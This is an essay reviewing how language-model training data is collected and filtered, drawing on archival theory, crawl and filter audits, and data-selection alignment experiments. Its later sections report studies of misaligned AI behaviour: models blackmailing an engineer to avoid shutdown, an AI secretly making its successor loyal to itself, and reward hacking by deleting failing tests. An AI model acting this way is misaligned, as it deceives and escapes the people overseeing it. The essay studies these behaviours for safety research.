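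The case for transparency is stronger for training data than for archives. Someone using an archive can look through the catalogue and notice that a strike is missing, but someone who asks a chatbot about the strike sees only the answer. They can't tell whether the dockworkers' side was missing from the training data or was included but had little influence, and they have no record to check unless the developer has published an account of how the data was selected.

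### Copies and repetition

An archive often holds the only copy of a record, so a decision to destroy it is final. Developers usually work with copies. If a filter drops a retired dockworker's page about a 1972 strike, the page is still on its website and probably in Common Crawl, so a developer who regrets the filter can change it for the next model. The strongest reason for the American system of public notice and a 45-day wait before records are destroyed is that nobody can undo a mistake, and that reason doesn't apply to most filtering.

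Websites disappear, and Desai and colleagues point out that a corpus may hold the only surviving copy of a page that its owner has edited or deleted. They add that C4, the corpus built from the April 2019 crawl, now exists in so many copies that its contents are unlikely to be lost. But corpora usually keep only the text, without images or layout, so they are poor substitutes for web archives.

Maemura's *Archives as Data and Data as Archives* lists uniqueness, authenticity, interrelatedness and provenance among the archival properties that also apply to training datasets. Uniqueness may describe the records of how the data was selected better than it describes the texts themselves. Only one copy may exist of the prompt an engineer gave to a labelling model, or of the discussion in which a team settled on a threshold. If the company deletes these records, nobody can reconstruct the decision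 from the crawl, so archivists' arguments against careless destruction apply fully to them.

For the texts themselves, inclusion is more often irreversible than exclusion. The Pile's makers took the dataset off the web after a copyright complaint about Books3, a collection of books inside it, but people still use it. Developers also can't easily make a model forget a text it has learned from. American archivists seek comment before an agency destroys records, but for contested training data, the time for outside comment is before the developer adds the material or publishes the corpus.

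Developers also control how often a model sees each text, and repetition has measurable effects. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) cites work linking how often a term appears in the training data to how well models do arithmetic with it, and similar work on questions about rarely mentioned people and things.

This is a problem for the lesson about inclusivity. Suppose a developer followed Jo and Gebru's plan and collected 10 million tokens of oral history from rural America. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, that is 0.001%. Showing it to the model ten times would raise its share to about 0.01%. The developer could truthfully say the corpus included rural speech, but the model might behave almost exactly as it would have without it. A mission statement for a corpus therefore needs to give proportions as well as topics. Archival practice offers little help in setting those proportions,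 because including a group in an archive mainly makes its records available to anyone who looks.

### Caswell's objection

Archivists keep records in context, and training removes most of that context. Desai and colleagues note that even before training, most corpora come with little or no information about the setting in which people wrote the texts. In "Against Archival Collections as Data", a position statement published in *Collections as Data* (2023), the archival scholar Michelle Caswell makes the more basic objection that turning archives into data can strip them of their context and meaning.

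Caswell was objecting to what computation does to archives, which is a separate question from what archivists can teach AI developers. But if she is right, archivists' methods for keeping records together may have little to offer once software has cut the records into tokens and shuffled them. Calling the result an archive, even an informal one, could also make it seem more authoritative than it is.

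Archivists in workshops that Maemura helped run in Toronto and Illinois also hesitated to trust AI with the messy ways archives organise knowledge. They feared that computational methods would push aside the people whose lives and work the records describe. Archives are now also receiving requests for training material. The University of Virginia essay *Memory Without Origin* (2026) warns that unless an archive sets conditions on provenance beforehand, knowledge from its collections will circulate with no traceable origin.

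Caswell's objection seems right about what happens inside a model, but it is weaker as an argument against keeping context outside the model. A developer can store each document's source address, crawl date and filter scores, even if the model never sees them. An investigator could then group the dockworker's page with the others from its site and check what happened to all of them. The provenance lesson still applies here as a way for people to examine the corpus, but nobody should assume that these records give the model any sense of where a text came from.

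### Too much to read

Jo and Gebru acknowledge that scale may limit how far their recommendations transfer, since staff and record-keeping cost money. CuraWeb, for example, still had 23.2 billion documents after filtering. At a minute per document and 1,800 working hours a year, one person would need about 215,000 years to read them.

But archivists don't read everything either, as the sampling of the FBI's files showed. Niu's *Appraisal and Selection for Digital Curation* lists statistical sampling and risk analysis as selection methods alongside appraisal proper. For *Bots, Seeds and People*, Summers and Punzalan (2016) interviewed people who choose web content for archives. They describe a mix of human and automated decisions already in use, to which archivists have applied older theories of appraisal with varying success.

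Three of the four levels of review at the Hoover archives would work for a corpus. A company can adopt a mission, write a collecting policy and appraise whole sources, such as a forum or a newspaper, before its software scores individual pages. The last level, in which a person goes through the documents, is feasible only for samples. Language models could do some of that reading, but they would apply whatever standard was in their instructions, so a committee would still need to review those instructions.

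Scale is therefore a weaker excuse for poor records than it seems, because the number of decisions people make doesn't grow with the number of pages. One threshold may remove a billion documents and still take only a paragraph to explain. Commercial secrecy is a harder problem, because a company that can easily write that paragraph may still prefer not to publish it. Consortia and codes of ethics have little influence over a company that doesn't want to take part.

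### What nobody has tested

None of these works tests whether archival practice produces a better-aligned model. Jo and Gebru redesigned WebText only on paper. Desai and colleagues compared what developers had published about four corpora, and the critics of the Data Provenance Initiative worked from its papers. ROOTS did lead to a model, BLOOM, but BLOOM differed from other models in many ways besides how people chose its data, so it can't show whether archival practice improves alignment.

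Nobody seems to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026 either. In *Archives and AI* (2021), Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues named applying record-keeping principles to AI's own data as a direction for future work. Interest has grown since. The introduction to a special journal issue, *AI & Archives*, cautiously describes an "archival turn in AI research", and according to Northeastern University's *Data Ark*, the AI Provenance Index is developing frameworks for documenting and citing training datasets. But this work is mostly about understanding and describing corpora. Technical researchers do compare models trained on different selections of data. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) divides their selection methods into hand-written rules and judgements by models. An archival collecting policy could supply either the rules or the instructions for the judging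 model.

A fair test would build two corpora of the same size from one crawl, one with a standard quality filter and the other under a written policy that appraised whole sources and used criteria agreed with the people affected. Researchers would train identical models on both and compare their behaviour on tests chosen in advance. This could test the effects of inclusivity, consent and source-level appraisal, which all change the training texts, but not the effect of documentation. Identical corpora would produce equivalent models however well each was documented. Better records can improve a model's alignment only if somebody reads them, finds a mistake and gets the developer to change the next corpus.

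## Audits: whose writing survives collection and filtering

Nobody can correct a corpus without knowing what is missing from it. Since about 2021, researchers have audited corpora and filters to see whose writing gets through. Archivists call what is missing from a record a silence, and long before these audits they were arguing about how silences arise and whether all of them are bad.

### How silences arise

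Trouillot's *Silencing the past* (2015, first published in 1995) describes four moments when silences enter history: when people make sources, when they assemble sources into archives, when historians retrieve facts to tell a story, and when people decide in retrospect what mattered. Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist, thought of silencing as something people do, writing that "one 'silences' a fact or an individual as a silencer silences a gun" (quoted in Overland's *Silencing the past*, 2020).

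The first two moments matter most for a training corpus. The retired dockworker has to put his memories online, and then the crawl has to collect his page and the filters have to keep it.

Verne Harris was an archivist in South Africa as apartheid ended, when the outgoing state destroyed huge volumes of public records to keep its secrets. In *The archival sliver*, he calls what researchers finally get to see "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver" and argues that archives express and help maintain the power relations of their time.

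The image suits a corpus because losses at successive stages compound. If each of four stages keeps 90% of a group's writing, only about 66% survives, but most audits cover a single stage and so would find a loss of just 10%.

Michelle Caswell, the archival scholar who objected to treating archives as data, uses the term "symbolic annihilation", borrowed from media studies, for what happens when members of a group look for themselves in the record and find nothing, or only a caricature. In 2008 she co-founded a community archive, the South Asian American Digital Archive.

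But some people would rather not be in the record. Kieran Hegarty, who studied national web archives, argued in 2022 that archivists shouldn't assume every silence is a gap to fill, because absence "can reflect people expressing agency over the contexts in which they interact". A woman who deletes the blog she wrote at fifteen makes that kind of choice, as does a support group that blocks crawlers from its forum. An audit that only counts missing pages can't distinguish these people from those whose writing was removed by a filter.

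### What never reaches a crawler

The figures are poorest for text that nobody put online, because auditors have nothing to sample. The best indirect evidence comes from research on African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 filters over tweets, hip hop lyrics and transcripts of recorded conversations. Eleven of the filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics. But transcripts of everyday speech are rarely online, so they seldom reach the filters. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the representation of this variety more than filtering does.

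Other text was once online but no longer is. Summers (2020), in *Legibility Machines*, cites an estimate that about a quarter of all links break every seven years, and rates as high as 50% in scholarly publishing and law.

Common Crawl also misses much of what is still online. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) compared the domains in Common Crawl's July to September 2026 crawls with national registries. The crawls recorded 13.4% of registered domains in Germany, 18.3% in Hungary, 22.7% in the Czech Republic and 23.7% in Slovakia. For Poland, Lawenda added nine earlier crawls and followed links, which brought coverage to 31.0%.

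Many registered domains have no website, so these percentages understate the crawl's coverage of actual sites. The Slovak registry publishes its full list of domains, which allowed a fairer test. Lawenda drew 10,000 Slovak domains at random and found that 7,787 answered a request. Of those, 2,010 (about 26%) were on the Common Crawl list. Some of the rest were probably placeholder pages. A developer who combines snapshots from many years will also reach more sites than one who uses only three months of snapshots.

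The text that the crawl does collect seems broadly similar to popular sites in subject and language. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared a random billion tokens from a 2025 crawl with the million most visited websites. The two looked alike, except that the crawl had less adult content and more German. The comparison can't show whether small local-history sites are missing, because few of them are among the million most visited.

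AI companies also run their own crawlers. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, reported that OpenAI's GPTBot reached 28.97% of those sites, down from 35.46% a year earlier. It also reported that more customers were blocking the crawler.

### What site owners withdraw

Site owners can use a robots.txt file, which specifies the pages each crawler may fetch, to ask crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary. Liu et al. (2025) tested crawlers on websites they controlled and found that those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file.

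In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files from the million most visited sites. They found that 9.5% of the sites disallowed CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. The share that disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot varied greatly by type of site. The table's ratings of news outlets come from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Sites | Share refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Million most visited | 10.6% |
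| Thousand most visited | 25.2% |
| Shopping sites | 4.0% |
| Education sites | 9.0% |
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
| News outlets rated high for factual reporting | 55.4% |
| News outlets rated mixed | 8.4% |
| News outlets rated low | 3.7% |

Politically neutral outlets refused most often, at 58.0%, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different list of sites. Ten of the 14 most popular misinformation sites it examined by hand put no limits on AI crawlers. More recently, the news-standards body IPTC reported in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3% of the sites it checks refuse CCBot.

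Some newspapers refuse most AI crawlers but admit those of a company that pays them. *Le Monde*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* all admit OpenAI's crawlers and explicitly refuse others. A corpus may therefore lack their reporting because its developer has not paid for a licence.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for the effect in FineWeb, a widely used English corpus that Hugging Face made from Common Crawl. Text from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% of the corpus in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. Text from sites shared mainly by supporters of one US party rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, an increase of about 12%. They don't claim that refusals caused the change. Elsewhere in the paper, they compare the periods before and after 2023 and report much larger increases, of 54.6% for sites on the left and 43.5% for those on the right, so the direction of the change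 is clearer than its size.

Old snapshots can still contain text that its owner has withdrawn. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb that Hugging Face selected for educational value. More than a fifth of its text from before 2024 came from pages whose site owners, by August 2025, had told Common Crawl not to collect them. A developer who trains on the old snapshots gets a fuller corpus by using text whose owners have since refused collection. The educational quality of newer FineWeb releases hadn't fallen by Hugging Face's selection measure, since 9.7% of text from 2022 onwards qualified, compared with 8.3% of earlier text.

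The share of popular sites that refuse AI training is a poor guide to the share across the rest of the web. In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million reachable sites in five countries and found that the share refusing AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Among the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, it was 31.3%.

Lawenda also tried to establish who had made each refusal, which Hegarty's argument depends on. Software suppliers' default settings accounted for 78% of refusals on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak list. Nearly all of these came from one company, the e-commerce platform Shoptet. In August or September 2026 it seems to have added a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search engines but refuses AI training. Shopkeepers can change the setting, but most have left it alone. Across the platforms studied, default refusals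 covered 60% to 95% of a platform's sites. Where owners had to switch the refusal on themselves, no more than 2.1% did.

Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". A Czech shopkeeper may be happy with Shoptet's decision or may never have heard of it, and a survey of owners could show which. A robots.txt file that seems to express a site owner's choice often reflects a supplier's product decision, and a supplier that writes no refusal is also deciding for its customers.

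Refusals also distort the audits. In the random Slovak sample, 4.78% of the sites missing from the Common Crawl list refused AI training, compared with 2.94% of those on it. The difference came from sites that block CCBot and so rarely appear on a list based on its crawls. Anyone counting refusals only on that list would have missed about a third of those in Slovakia.

Websites can refuse collection in their terms of service as well as in robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, which found that robots.txt restricted 5% of the C4 corpus and terms of service restricted 45%. Lawenda found refusals in the terms of fewer than one site in a thousand. The results conflict less than they appear to, because Lawenda searched only for refusals of data mining or AI training and counted a tiny shop the same as a newspaper.

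### Word lists, school newspapers and "about me" pages

The first well-known audit of a filter, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021), found that C4's list of "bad words" disproportionately removed African American English and also removed harmless text about gay and lesbian people. Deas and colleagues later found that applying the list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or about 8%, but cut documents that a classifier labelled as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, or 37%.

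For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of quality filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which scores a page by its resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. They ran it on articles from American high school newspapers, which suited the test because the writers were all students doing roughly the same job and their schools' locations were known. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. On other texts, the scores didn't track factual accuracy or literary prizes, so it is hard to say the filter was picking out better writing.

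For *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million web pages on which website creators describe themselves. They extracted the creators' occupations, interests and locations, and ran ten quality and language filters on the pages. Some of the quality filters selected largely by subject matter, and language filters failed to recognise some English from certain parts of the world.

### Filters that are themselves models

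Deas and colleagues also ran their 16 filters, which use trained models to assess language, toxicity or quality, on web pages from RedPajama-v2, a large pool of lightly filtered text. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove pages that a classifier associated with African American speakers than pages it associated with white speakers.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt this finding. Three native speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4 that the classifier had labelled as African American Language. They found features of the variety in 45% of the texts labelled with the lowest confidence, but in only 23% of those labelled with the highest. Many of the others were lists of search terms and performers' names, such as Lil Wayne.

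The filter test used pages that the classifier scored at 0.8 or above. In C4, the speakers confirmed fewer than a third of the labels in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the test pages weren't in the dialect at all, and some may have been text that a filter should remove, such as lists of search terms. The 37% loss from C4 has the same weakness, since it relies on the same classifier. A different program provides some independent evidence that the effect is real. It looks for grammatical features such as the "be" in "he be driving", and it found every feature less often after the word list was applied.

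The educational filter behind FineWeb-Edu raises the same difficulty. Hugging Face had a language model rate half a million snippets for educational value, then trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings. Documents labelled as African American Language make up about 0.03% of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold drop. The filter would probably exclude an ordinary conversation between neighbours in any dialect, because it isn't educational in the intended sense. It would probably exclude a page of rappers' names for the same reason. Someone would have to read a sample of what the filter removed to tell how much of the drop was real speech.

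Quality classifiers also carry assumptions from one language to another. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes an attempt to cover more languages by adding examples to a classifier's training data. For Arabic, models trained on text chosen by the extended classifier did slightly worse on benchmarks than models trained without filtering. In the final comparison, keeping 56% of the text worked better than keeping 10 to 20%, whichever classifier was used. These results weaken the usual defence of a strict filter, that the model gains enough ability to justify the lost text, though the test didn't measure whose Arabic was removed.

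### Seven filters and the same names

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compares many filters on the same text by the gender and origin of the people named in it, which none of those audits does. It also surveys what developers disclose about filtering. The paper uses five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, each with about 103,000 English documents. Software picked out people's names and matched them to entries in Wikipedia and the related database Wikidata, which supplied each person's gender and origin.

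Each sample contained on average about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people. Of these, 85,276 were of Western men, 22,185 of Western women, 15,272 of post-colonial men and 5,292 of post-colonial women. The study uses "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans. Women therefore accounted for about 21.5% of mentions before any filter ran.

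Stranisci and Hardmeier then applied seven filters. Two were word lists: the Shutterstock list, which is mostly about sex and was used for C4, and a list of slurs from Hatebase. Three were toxicity classifiers. The last two were quality filters of the GPT-3 type, one trained to prefer pages like Wikipedia and the other pages like WebText. The table gives the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed. The last column is calculated from their figures.

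| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 21.2% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 21.4% |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 21.5% |
| FastText | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 21.4% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 21.4% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 22.1% |
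| Quality, WebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 24.7% |

The Shutterstock list removed Western women's mentions at almost twice the rate of Western men's, but it removed so little overall that women's share of the remaining mentions only fell from about 21.5% to 21.2%. The WebText filter had a much larger effect, raising women's share to 24.7% by removing 44.6% of Western men's mentions and 33.1% of Western women's. If a developer used both, and they removed text independently of each other, women's share would be about 24.4%.

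Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the quality filters out of their discussion of harm to women because those filters were poor at finding toxic text. The Wikipedia filter kept more than 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, but only 85% of sentences overall. This is a good reason not to treat quality filtering as a safety measure, but its effect on representation is the largest in the table and shouldn't be ignored.

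They also write that the word lists and toxicity classifiers always remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. This is true when all women are pooled and compared with all men, and the group with the highest removal rate of the four is always a group of women, but it isn't true in every comparison between groups. Hatebase removed 0.6% of post-colonial men's mentions and 0.5% of Western women's, and Perspective removed the same share of mentions for post-colonial women and men. Perspective's gap between Western women and men is 0.02 percentage points, or about four mentions in a sample of 22,185. The table gives no margins of error, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The evidence that women's mentions are removed more often is much stronger for the Shutterstock list, FastText and profanity-check.

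The kind of text that produces the gap also matters. Among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't in the top five before filtering. A developer might want to remove much of that text. Among the post-colonial women whose mentions were removed, "model" joined the top five. The men whose mentions were removed had much the same occupations as men in general.

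Some of the matches are absurd. The words that most often triggered the Shutterstock list include "dick", which is also a man's name, so the list presumably removes some sentences about Dick Cheney. The most common Hatebase matches include "married to", a phrase found in many harmless biographies. People can object to these matches without a theory of archival silence, but someone has to look at them first.

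### Reading what the filters flagged

In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters and three guardrails (models that check what a finished chatbot receives or writes). They covered more identities by going beyond famous people and counting sentences with words for gender identities and nationalities. They also asked people to judge the flagged text.

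The study calculated its rates only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Among these, C4's word list, the Shutterstock list, flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, and 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans. The 99.3% means that when at least one filter flagged a sentence about Central Americans, the Shutterstock list almost always did, not that it removes nearly every such sentence. Measuring how often sentences about transgender people or Central Americans are removed from a corpus would also require the sentences that no filter flagged.

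The study therefore shows which filter removes most of the mentions that each group loses. It doesn't establish that these groups lose a larger share of their mentions overall, although it concludes that they do. For transgender people, a larger loss would fit what earlier audits found about word lists and sexuality.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure shouldn't be applied to flagged text in general. The students disagreed with each other on about 15% of the judgements.

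Their reasons are more informative than the percentage. In 76 cases they wanted to keep practical information. Dolma's toxicity classifier, for example, had flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart. In 54 cases they wanted to keep a political viewpoint, including ones that many people would find offensive. They disagreed about advertising for sex work, marking 41 sentences for removal because the wording treated sex workers as merchandise and 22 similar ones for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. A developer can't record in a toxicity score that both reasons applied.

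### Mentions, authors and users

Being mentioned in a corpus is different from having written part of it. Stranisci and Hardmeier count a mention of a woman when a male sportswriter describes a Serena Williams match, but they count nothing when an unknown woman writes about her own divorce. Their method can only find people notable enough for Wikipedia, which has more entries on men than women and more on Westerners than on others. So the rise in women's share of mentions under the WebText filter doesn't mean that women's writing did better, because a filter could keep more articles about women and fewer by them.

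The school newspapers and "about me" pages are better evidence of authorship, because the researchers knew something about the writers. Dialect is weaker evidence. In the filtered version of C4, the native speakers judged that 51% of the texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be by a human, and some came from companies imitating the style to sell things. A corpus can therefore contain more text in a dialect without containing more writing by its speakers. Caswell's symbolic annihilation includes this kind of misrepresentation, which counting documents can't detect.

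These measurements don't cover harm to the people who use a model, which researchers test separately by prompting the finished chatbot. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sent GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 prompts in ten varieties of English, including Jamaican, Nigerian and Scottish. Native speakers found more stereotyping and condescension in the replies to less prestigious varieties. Filters may have contributed, but OpenAI hasn't published the training data, and condescension could also come from text that the filters kept or from post-training.

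Adding more text in a dialect might not please its speakers either. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. People may want a chatbot to understand their dialect without imitating it. Deas and colleagues also warn that collecting more of a community's language without its consent could threaten its members' privacy, which is close to Hegarty's point about absence.

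Showing that a filter causes harm would require paired models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and the affected people would have to use both. A test of archival practice would also require paired models. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the effects of filtering on trained models to future work.

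## Experiments: what selecting text for values does to a model

The audits show whose writing a filter removes. Finding out how removing it affects a model requires training paired models, one with that writing and one without. This is expensive, so most researchers use small models or change only the last part of training.

### Removing bad text

Developers filter out toxic text on the reasonable assumption that a model trained on less abuse will produce less of it. Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that this worked, but that models trained on filtered text were also worse at recognising abuse. A forum that wanted a model to help its moderators might have done better with one trained on unfiltered text.

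By 2025 some researchers doubted that removing bad text was the best way to get a polite model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites Kenneth Li and colleagues, who found that including some bad text early in training made bad behaviour easier to correct later. A model that has read toxic text can form a clear internal representation of it, which later training can use to steer the model away from it. The paper also cites Maini and colleagues, who combined filtering with rewriting. An archivist who rewrote an offensive letter would destroy its value as evidence, but a developer can keep the original and train on the rewritten version.

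Removal makes more sense when the developer wants the model to lack certain knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Kyle O'Brien, who co-wrote *Alignment Pretraining*, led work in 2025 in which strict filtering left models deeply ignorant of the technical topics it targeted. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Anthropic described a way to confine such knowledge instead to parts of the model that a developer can switch on or off. This is closer to how an archive handles secret files, which it keeps but doesn't show to everyone.

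### Fifteen million documents about AI

Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether training on text about AI makes models behave worse. A model told that it is an AI system may predict what such a system would do, and many of the AI systems in its corpus are fictional ones that turn against people.

The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They pretrained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained it on another 50 billion. The first model's text was unfiltered.

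For the second model, the researchers removed most text about AI with a blocklist. It flagged any document containing a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer", or a combination of terms such as "robot" with "kills". The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the midtraining text, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining text. They had designed the list to miss as little as possible, so it also flagged a podcast excerpt that was mostly an advertisement for a free course on networking.

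The other two models read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of it. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts about AI risk and had it write 2,671 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Other language models then wrote thousands of documents for each question, including news reports, lectures and research papers, that describe an AI facing a similar choice and explain what it did and why. One model read the half of the nearly 15 million documents in which the AI takes the aligned action, and the other read the half in which it takes the misaligned one.

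Claude also wrote 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers made no documents for these questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
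| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing text about AI. The result for the textbook questions suggests that the model hadn't simply memorised answers. But the same writer produced both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same fears, so the second set tested whether the model could answer similar new questions more than it tested the model's character.

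The figures for the other models are harder to interpret. With two options, a model that answered at random would choose the misaligned one half of the time, so 45%, 40% and 51% are all fairly close to guessing. The unfiltered model was also the most inclined to favour an answer because of its position, so some of its misaligned choices may have come from confusion rather than from imitating the misaligned AIs it had read about. A variant of the experiment gives better evidence that bad examples do harm. In it, the researchers added the misaligned documents only at the very end of base training, and the model chose the misaligned action on 74% of the article questions and 68% of the textbook ones, which guessing can't explain.

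### After post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, and the differences shrank but didn't disappear. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made the misaligned choice on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with aligned examples.

Oddly, the model that had read misaligned examples throughout its training did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the fault easier to correct, an effect Kenneth Li's team had found. But the models that read the misaligned examples late stayed at about 45% on the article questions, worse than the unfiltered model. The timing of exposure may therefore determine whether it helps or harms, though each model was trained only once, so chance could explain part of the difference.

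Aligned examples worked well even when they were added late. Adding half a billion tokens of them at the end of base training brought the rate after post-training to 15%, compared with 13% when eleven times as many were spread over the whole run. A full run cost around $35,000 even for these small models, so it helps that a developer who can add documents at the end can try several versions of them on one base model.

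The researchers describe the loss in the models' other abilities as minimal. On average, scores on seven standard tests fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when aligned examples appeared throughout training, and to 0.47 when they came late. Some tests showed larger drops. With examples throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physical tasks. Few developers would consider drops of that size minimal in a commercial model. Without repeat runs, however, nobody can tell how much of the decline came from the documents.

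Tice and colleagues also tested ordinary open models of similar size. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which had far more training and no such intervention, made the misaligned choice on 15% of the article questions without special instructions. Its predecessor, Olmo 2, did so on 17%, or 8% when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The synthetic documents therefore brought a lightly trained model to about the level that a standard recipe reaches with more training. The experiment doesn't show how much they would add to a model already at that level.

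### What a two-option question can measure

Each test question takes one turn and offers two answers, one of which usually sounds like what a conscientious employee would do. Choosing the right answer is much easier than behaving well for hours on a real task with tools, a deadline and no supervision. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and say their models were too weak for more realistic tests. They used only one size of model, trained mainly on English, and left out the stage of post-training in which a model practises tasks for rewards.

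Language models also wrote both the questions and the documents. The documents paraphrased the situations in the questions and explained which action the AI preferred, so they may have taught the models a way of talking about AI safety that scored well on the test. Tice and colleagues also tried material less closely tied to the questions, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of Huckleberry Finn in which Huck travels with a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well. The researchers suspect that too much of each story was about plot and scenery, or that such small models couldn't apply its lessons to the very different situations in the test. They also acknowledge that the similarity between the main documents and the test may explain most of the difference in results.

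A personality questionnaire gave some independent evidence. Before post-training, the model trained with aligned examples scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy than the unfiltered one, but post-training removed most of that difference. The two models differed little on ordinary traits such as openness and agreeableness, even before post-training.

### Should a model read about AI risk?

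Some AI researchers objected that a model that has read nothing about AI risk won't recognise it. Most text that explains why an AI's action is good or bad is about AI. Reward hacking, for example, means getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as by deleting a failing test. A model that has never read about reward hacking may be less likely to try it at first. But if it discovers the trick during post-training and is rewarded, it will have learned nothing that identifies the trick as wrong. It would also give poor advice to anyone working on the problem.

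Tice and colleagues largely agree. They write that their filtered model probably didn't know the considerations involved, while their aligned documents often show an AI weighing a harmful action and rejecting it. They recommend adding good examples over trying to remove every bad one, though they would still filter some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Kyle O'Brien later wrote online that adding positive text had helped so much more than filtering that the team didn't make filtering a central recommendation. He also complained that people on Twitter had mocked the paper for telling researchers to stop discussing AI risk, which it doesn't do.

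The results give this reply limited support. Filtering the corpus in addition to adding aligned examples lowered misaligned choices on the article questions from 9% to 4% before post-training. After post-training, the filtered version was slightly worse, at 16% against 13%. The experiment did not test the objection itself. That would require putting a filtered and an unfiltered model through training that rewards cheating and comparing how much each cheats.

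### Teaching a model its own constitution

Anthropic has used synthetic documents on much larger models. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies, including its own, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training was chat, so a model acting alone with access to a company's email drew on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in such a scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

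The team tried to change those expectations with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and with stories about AIs that behave admirably. Few of these texts resembled the test. Many of the stories showed an AI setting a boundary or coping with criticism in an ordinary difficult conversation. With a large mix of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Stories had hardly helped in Tice and colleagues' experiments. They may have helped here because the models were more capable or because the stories narrated the character's reasoning at length.

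Kutasov and colleagues also compared examples of good behaviour with explanations of it. They first trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave in situations very like the tests. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised a *user* who faced a dilemma, worked equally well on these tests and better on a broader assessment. A filter for honest behaviour would accept every transcript in the first set, though that set helped much less, so selecting texts by what happens in them may miss much of what makes them useful.

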